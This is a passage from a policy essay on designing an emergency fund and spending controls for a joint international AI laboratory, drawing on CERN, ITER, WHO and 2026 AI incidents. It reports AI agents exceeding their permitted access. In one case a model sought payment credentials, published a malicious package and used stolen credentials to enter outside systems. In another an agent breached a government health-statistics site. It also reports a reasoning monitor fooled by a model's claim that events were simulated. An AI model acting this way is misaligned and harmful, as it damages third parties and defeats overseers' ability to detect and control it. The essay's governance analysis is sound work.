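| Money for surprises | A reserve for design changes, which the Director-General allocates | No separate reserve, but wide freedom to move money within the budget |
| Members' payments | Cash and parts | Cash |
| Council meetings | June and November in 2024 | Four a year |
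| Faster decisions | Extraordinary meetings | Email vote on urgent contracts within three working days |

Whether members pay in cash probably matters most. More than a third of what ITER's members contributed in 2024 came as parts and other contributions in kind, which the Director-General cannot spend on other needs. ITER's reserve partly makes up for this by giving the Director-General money to offer the agencies. At CERN, nearly the whole budget can serve as a reserve if the Director-General is willing to divert money from those who expected it.

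A council that can decide quickly can partly replace a reserve, but neither Director-General can count on a quick decision. ITER's extraordinary meeting of March 2015 came four months after the Council had nominated Bigot, so it is weak evidence of how fast members would act in a crisis. CERN's Finance Committee can hold extra meetings, and its chair can make them remote, according to its terms of reference (CERN, 2022). But only the Council, the chair or at least five members can request these meetings, so the Director-General must first persuade one of them to do so. Even then, members may need months to agree on new money, as they did in 2022 and 2023.

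Neither arrangement closely resembles the CFE. A relief official can spend money on events and in countries that nobody specified in advance. ITER's fund pays for changes to a single machine, and CERN's Director-General can redirect money only towards objectives that the Council has already approved.

A 2001 dispute over the Large Hadron Collider gives members some reason for this caution. The collider's cost had suddenly risen, and CERN blamed the lack of a contingency in the original budget. Roger Cashmore, CERN's director of research for collider programmes, told Physics Today that the Council had approved the machine in 1996 together with a budget cut of CHF 900 million. Hermann Schunck, a German official and vice-president of the Council, thought managers had not taken the tight budget seriously, because they had started new programmes.

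Both men may have been right. A new kind of machine is likely to go over budget if the budget has no margin, but managers who know they have one may spend less carefully. Members could reduce that risk by limiting a reserve to accidents. They would still have to decide whether accidents include faults in the laboratory's own equipment, such as the faulty connection that started CERN's 2008 accident.

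## Whether such a fund would work for the director of a joint AI laboratory

A joint AI laboratory would develop advanced AI models with money, staff and computers from several governments, much as CERN's members share a particle collider. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, called for such an international research effort in 2017. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, in which a multinational consortium would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced systems. Governments have also discussed institutions that would supervise AI companies without building AI themselves. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

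Whichever version governments chose, the director's power to spend in a crisis would depend mostly on the laboratory's financial rules, as it does at CERN and ITER. A laboratory that trained AI models would have ordinary cost overruns, but it could also harm outsiders. Models belonging to the private companies Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other people's computer systems in 2026. The reserve would therefore have to pay both for the laboratory's own problems, as ITER's does, and for protecting the public, as WHO's does.

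### What the money would be for

The director would need to find out what the model had done, which can take a great deal of computing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of a model's reasoning and actions, and found three of the incidents. After finding the fourth in August, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At an assumed price of one dollar per review, the second pass would have cost $9.2 million, and reviewing every transcript would have cost about $481 million.

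The laboratory would also have to test its other models for the same fault. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Such tests may not get cheaper even as computing does. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), larger models and longer reasoning have offset the savings, and in some cases exceeded them.

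Outside investigators would be another expense. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an eight-week investigation that the two can extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The fees for a few dozen specialists would be small for a large laboratory, but this kind of access is harder to arrange, and the fund could not buy it.

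The laboratory might have to rebuild some systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July 2026 the company shut down a computing service that it used for training, after discovering that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) had compromised its research infrastructure. The company later restored the service with tighter restrictions. The laboratory would also have to warn the people it had harmed and perhaps compensate them. In the Mythos 5 incident, 15 systems installed a malicious software package that the model had published. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

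Stopping work could be the largest cost, but an emergency fund need not cover it, because the laboratory's budget would already pay for most of the salaries, buildings and electricity. The laboratory would mainly lose time. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. A laboratory with a budget of $2 billion a year spends about $5.5 million a day, so two weeks of complete inactivity would waste about $77 million, most of it already budgeted.

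Even the lost time may be less than it seems, because researchers find other uses for the computers. On 7 August OpenAI placed extra restrictions on Astra, a model that showed early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Astra-class models had therefore used about a quarter of the computing OpenAI analysed, and the total fell by only about 2%.

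### Whether lack of money caused the trouble in 2026

Anthropic's main problem was that it didn't know about the incidents. An outside company had built all four security tests. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one incident happened in January 2026, seven months before Anthropic found it. A fund that could release money within 24 hours would not have helped during those months.

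Anthropic also misjudged the incidents at first. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the targets were real, and had acted recklessly. It attributed the weaker first analysis partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

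OpenAI made the opposite choice after one of its agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Stage | Time taken | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI's security team had recorded it, by 12 August | 54 days | Knowledge |
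| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September | 29 days | A decision to tell the agency |
| From the email until the agency's staff began to deal with it | 35.5 hours | Someone watching the inbox |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | Nine days | A quick route to senior officials |

Lack of money did not cause a delay at any stage. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Because it waited, a government agency remained unaware of a security hole in its server for another 29 days. Anthropic's haste led to a mistaken first explanation, which it corrected two months later. The comparison favours early notice, even when the first account is likely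 to be partly wrong.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government plans to penalise AI companies that do not report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a national regulator might be unable to fine a joint laboratory, and the laboratory's own rules would have to set the deadline for reporting incidents.

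*OpenAI就其智能体擅访澳医保数据致歉* (Qi and Nie, 2026) reports that OpenAI later promised to help fund the cyber defences of Australian government agencies. The promise came more than three months after the breach, when even a slow governing body would have had time to meet.

| | Money | Authority | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in the security tests | No sign of a shortage | Needed to open records to METR and to set conditions for test partners | Lacking for up to seven months |
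| OpenAI's agent in Australia | No sign of a shortage | Available, but OpenAI waited to use it | Lacking for up to 54 days |

Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for an investigation from their general resources, which makes their example weaker evidence against a fund than it first appears. A joint laboratory might have committed its whole budget to particular projects, or received much of it as equipment. Its director could then be as short of usable money as WHO was in 2014. A reserve would give the director roughly the same freedom to spend that the head of a rich company already has.

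Authority could also be a bigger problem for the director of a joint laboratory. Anthropic has since set conditions that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. In a joint laboratory, a member government might have supplied the faulty test as part of its contribution, and the director might need that government's consent to change it.

### Harm that costs nothing

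A spending ceiling protects members against waste, but it protects everyone else only if the harm an action can do grows with its cost. Suppose no available action does more than *k* dollars of harm for each dollar spent. An official who may spend *L* dollars can then do at most *k* × *L* dollars of harm, and halving the ceiling halves that maximum. But if an available action does enormous harm and costs almost nothing, no practical ceiling would prevent it, and if it costs nothing, even a ceiling of zero would allow it.

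Relief work roughly fits the favourable case. If a WHO official releases $500,000 for an outbreak that would have ended anyway, the loss is about $500,000 that another country could have used. The fit is imperfect because a badly run vaccination campaign can make people refuse later ones. Still, a smaller budget usually limits the damage an official can do.

At an AI laboratory, the harm an action can do depends much less on how much it costs. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The weights may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce but almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall the copies. A director could also connect a model to the internet, turn off a monitoring system or delay telling a government about a breach without spending any of the emergency fund.

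The Mythos 5 incident shows that a lack of money gives little protection, because serious harm can be done at practically no cost. The model needed an email address to publish its package, and an email provider required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email provider, published the package and used a password or similar credential from one of the 15 affected systems to enter a security company's database. This was an AI model's conduct, not a director's decision.

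None of this is a reason to refuse the director a fund, since a director without one could release weights just as cheaply. But members would be mistaken to assume that agreeing on a low spending limit had limited what the director could do. A limit on money or computing is more useful against a danger that requires a lot of both, such as a crash programme to train a more capable model.

### Restraints that do not depend on price

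Members could restrict the fund to a list of permitted uses, such as investigation, re-testing, repairs, warnings, and help for those harmed. The list would stop the director from hiring permanent staff with emergency money, but it would be less effective at keeping out research, because testing and training can be the same activity. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing OpenAI used for training experiments on Astra-class models went to runs intended to test new safety and security measures. Anthropic found that adding certain kinds of training reduced the biased reasoning behind its incidents. An auditor would struggle to tell whether such training repaired an old model or developed a better one.

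Computing needs its own limit because the laboratory would already own or rent most of its machines. If the director moved them from climate research to an urgent AI experiment, the emergency account might show no expense. The amount of computing that a dollar limit allows also changes from month to month.

An emergency fund the size of the UN Secretary-General's $8 million may be too small for a joint AI laboratory. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), cited in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In mid-August the median was a little over $600. The heaviest users use up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

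| AI use per researcher per day | Researcher-days that $8 million buys | Time for a team of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $600 (median, mid-August 2026) | 13,333 | 133 days |
| $2,400 (median, October 2026) | 3,333 | 33 days |
| $23,000 (heaviest users) | 348 | 3.5 days |

At October's median rate, $8 million would pay for a team of 100 investigators to use AI for a little over a month, which is useful for a first response. At August's rate, it would have lasted four times as long, only because researchers were using less AI.

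Indexing the limit would not solve this. An $8 million limit that grew at the rate Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* would reach about $33 billion in a year. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), so a limit tied to that price would shrink to about $600,000 in a year at that rate. Members could avoid both outcomes by limiting what share of the laboratory's computers the director may reassign, and for how long. But OpenAI's experience in August suggests that the share must cover all models together, since work restricted on one model soon moves to others.

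Only a second signature directly restricts actions that cost little, because members can require it for the action itself, whatever the action costs. For example, they could require both the director and an independent safety officer to approve any transfer of weights. The laboratory's computers would have to enforce this, perhaps by requiring a separate key from each person, because otherwise the director could tell an engineer to copy the weights.

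The second person would also need to see the evidence independently. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A safety officer who read only the director's summary could make the same mistake.

The director should be able to halt a training run or disconnect a model at any hour without a second person's agreement. Requiring that agreement would be dangerous, because an unnecessary release could be permanent, while most unnecessary halts would only delay the laboratory's work. A director could abuse this power to block a rival's project, so a halt might lapse after two weeks unless the governing body extended it.

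### A worked example

The following example design uses assumed figures to show how the rules would interact at a laboratory with a yearly budget of $2 billion.

WHO made its Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE) large enough to cover several serious emergencies at once, and had past appeals and spending to work from. A new laboratory would have no such records. It could start by estimating the cost of responding to one serious incident for three months.

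| Expense | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators | 25 people for 12 weeks at $12,000 a week | $3.6 million |
| Computing for searches and re-testing | 100 staff for 60 days at $2,400 a day | $14.4 million |
| Rebuilding systems | Lump sum | $7 million |
| Warnings, help and first compensation | Lump sum | $5 million |
| **Total** | | **$30 million** |

The fund would hold $60 million, or 3% of the yearly budget, which is enough for two such incidents at once. Planning for two is sensible even if incidents are rare, because investigating the causes of one may uncover another. For example, OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing its records after a separate incident in July.

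The rules would be as follows:

- **Consent.** The director can release up to $8 million per incident and $16 million a year alone. A standing committee of three members' delegates can approve up to $30 million per incident and must answer within 24 hours. Anything larger goes to the full council, which must vote within 72 hours.
- **Computing.** The director can reassign up to 10% of the laboratory's computers for 14 days. The fund is charged list prices for their use, so that the dollar limits cover them too.
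- **Acts that need a second signature at any price.** These include transferring weights, turning off monitoring and giving an unreleased model access to the internet.
- **Notice.** The council hears of every release within 24 hours. Anyone the laboratory may have harmed hears within 72 hours of the discovery, however incomplete the facts.
- **Indexing.** The dollar limits rise with consumer prices, and the council reviews them every two years.
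- **Expiry.** Unspent money returns to the fund 90 days after its release. The whole arrangement ends after three years unless the council renews it.
- **Refilling.** Members owe whatever the fund spent, up to $60 million, as part of the next year's assessed contributions.

The three levels of consent resemble the UN's, but the UN's levels apply to permission to spend, whereas this fund's cash would already be in the account. No preset trigger would release the money, because the incidents of 2026 had little in common that an instrument could have measured at the time.

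Suppose on 3 March the laboratory discovers that an agent has left a security test and entered the systems of three companies. The director stops the tests and releases $5 million the same day. The council knows by 4 March and the companies by 6 March. On 13 March the investigators recommend searching all the test records from the past year. The director adds the remaining $3 million and asks the committee for $14 million, which it approves the next day. By mid-June the laboratory has spent $20 million of the $22 million and returned the rest, leaving $40 million in the fund.

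On 20 August another agent reads private files on a government server, and nobody at the laboratory notices until 13 October. The director then releases $8 million, which uses up the yearly allowance, and the committee approves another $22 million. The government hears about the breach by 16 October. In November it asks for $10 million to help repair its systems. This would bring spending on the incident above $30 million, so the full council has to vote on it, and the payment empties the fund.

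The design works financially. The first money is available on the day of each discovery, and the director alone decides how to spend at most $16 million of the $60 million. The government also learns of the breach within three days of its discovery. With OpenAI's 29-day delay, it would not have learned until 11 November.

The fund does not help with the 54 days before the discovery, because no notice period can begin until someone knows there is something to report. Better monitoring during the previous year would have been the most valuable spending, but it is an ordinary cost that the fund should not cover.

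The fund's size also leaves little margin. If both incidents had been discovered in March, the laboratory would have needed $62 million before any unspent money came back, slightly more than the fund held. With the dates as given, the account would be empty if a third incident occurred in December. The director would then have to take money from other projects, as CERN's director does, or wait for the council.

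The hardest case for the fund's rules involves no spending. Suppose that in October the security service of one member country offers to examine the agent and asks for a copy of its weights. The director is under pressure and believes the offer is sincere. Sending the file would cost almost nothing, so the three levels of consent would be irrelevant, but it would give one member a powerful model that the others had helped pay for. The safety officer could prevent the transfer by withholding the second signature, if the computers enforced the refusal. If both officials thought the offer was reasonable, the other members might learn of the transfer only afterwards, so the rules should probably refer any proposed transfer outside the laboratory to the council.

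### Routine use and reluctant members

An emergency fund at an AI laboratory would soon be spent on routine expenses. The UN's experience with recurring missions suggests how this happens, and AI incidents may be more frequent than new wars. If a laboratory discovers a faulty test every month, it has a routine testing problem and should pay to fix it from its regular budget.

Once the fund has paid for a type of expense twice, members could require that type to go into the next ordinary budget. The director might evade this rule by describing similar incidents differently, but an auditor could compare the descriptions. A strict rule would also stop the fund from paying for a third incident, even an urgent one. Members could instead allow the payment on condition that the director proposes a permanent remedy within, say, 90 days.

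The CFE depends on a few donors, and its balance is low because they have given less. Refilling the laboratory's fund through assessed contributions would avoid that dependence, but members could still pay late. If a country with a 25% share delayed its part of a $60 million refill, the fund would start the next year with $45 million.

The UN's penalty for late payment would put little pressure on governments to refill the fund. A member state can lose its vote in the General Assembly when it owes at least two years' contributions. Under the example above, a government that paid its regular dues but refused to pay its share of a full refill every year would take about 67 years to owe that much. The laboratory would need a more specific penalty, such as taking away a government's vote on the fund after one missed payment.

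Governments may object to compulsory refilling because it would remove their easiest means of restraining a director, which is to stop giving. In return, they would vote every three years on whether to renew the arrangement. To restrain the director, a government would then have to persuade others that the director had misused the money.

### When the facts are secret

Members can judge emergency spending only if they know what it was for. At an AI laboratory, an honest report might describe a security flaw that others could exploit. Australia accepted all 18 recommendations from its review of the OpenAI breach, including one to consider mandatory, "time-bound" reporting of AI safety incidents (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). But the government published only the recommendations and withheld the review itself, apparently for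 national security reasons.

Outside experts can face the same obstacle. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI.

Within days of releasing money from the fund, the laboratory could publish the date, the amount, the permitted use and the names of those who approved it, since these facts would rarely help an attacker. A small committee with security clearance could read the technical details. The published facts would let the laboratory's members check whether the director followed the rules, but would be much less useful for judging whether the spending was wise, because that depends on details only the committee would know.

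Secrecy between members is harder to manage. If an agent finds a weakness in one country's hospital network, telling the full council would also tell that country's rivals. The laboratory could inform the affected government within 72 hours and, until the weakness is repaired, tell the other members only how much was spent. Those members might then wait months to examine what they had paid for. A deadline for full disclosure to the committee would limit the wait, although a government with a serious security concern would probably ask for more time.

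### Alternatives to a cash fund

A laboratory could sign standby contracts with investigators, security firms and computing suppliers before anything goes wrong. UNICEF similarly agrees terms with its partners before a disaster. The main benefit for an AI laboratory would be settling in advance who may read which records. Anthropic and METR agreed on this after the incidents had come to light. Such contracts would be worth having whether or not the director also had a fund, but the laboratory would still need money to pay the contractors, and no set of contracts could cover every kind of harm a new model might do.

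Insurance would be better suited to compensating victims than to funding an investigation, because victims can often wait some weeks for payment, but a laboratory that has lost control of a model cannot wait for an insurer to assess its claim. Insurers would also find the risk hard to price because there have been only a few known incidents. They might exclude the worst cases, or pay only under conditions like those that kept the World Bank's pandemic insurance from helping Congo. A laboratory could reasonably insure against moderate claims and rely on its members to cover catastrophic ones.

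The strongest alternative to a fund is a council that can vote within hours. It would keep decisions with the members and could consider any action, including those that require no spending. This would be difficult in practice because every government would need a delegate who could be reached at night, understood the technical question and had permission to vote without consulting several ministries. CERN allows three working days even for urgent votes on contracts.

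Even a vote within six hours could come too late to stop a model. The shortest of Anthropic's test runs involved about 10 hours of active work, and the council could not begin until someone had noticed the problem. But the director needs hardly any money to stop the model, only the authority to do so. A quick council might handle the larger bills of the following days nearly as well as a director with $8 million. A laboratory whose members had proved that they could vote this fast could manage with a much smaller fund, perhaps only enough to bring in investigators for the first week.
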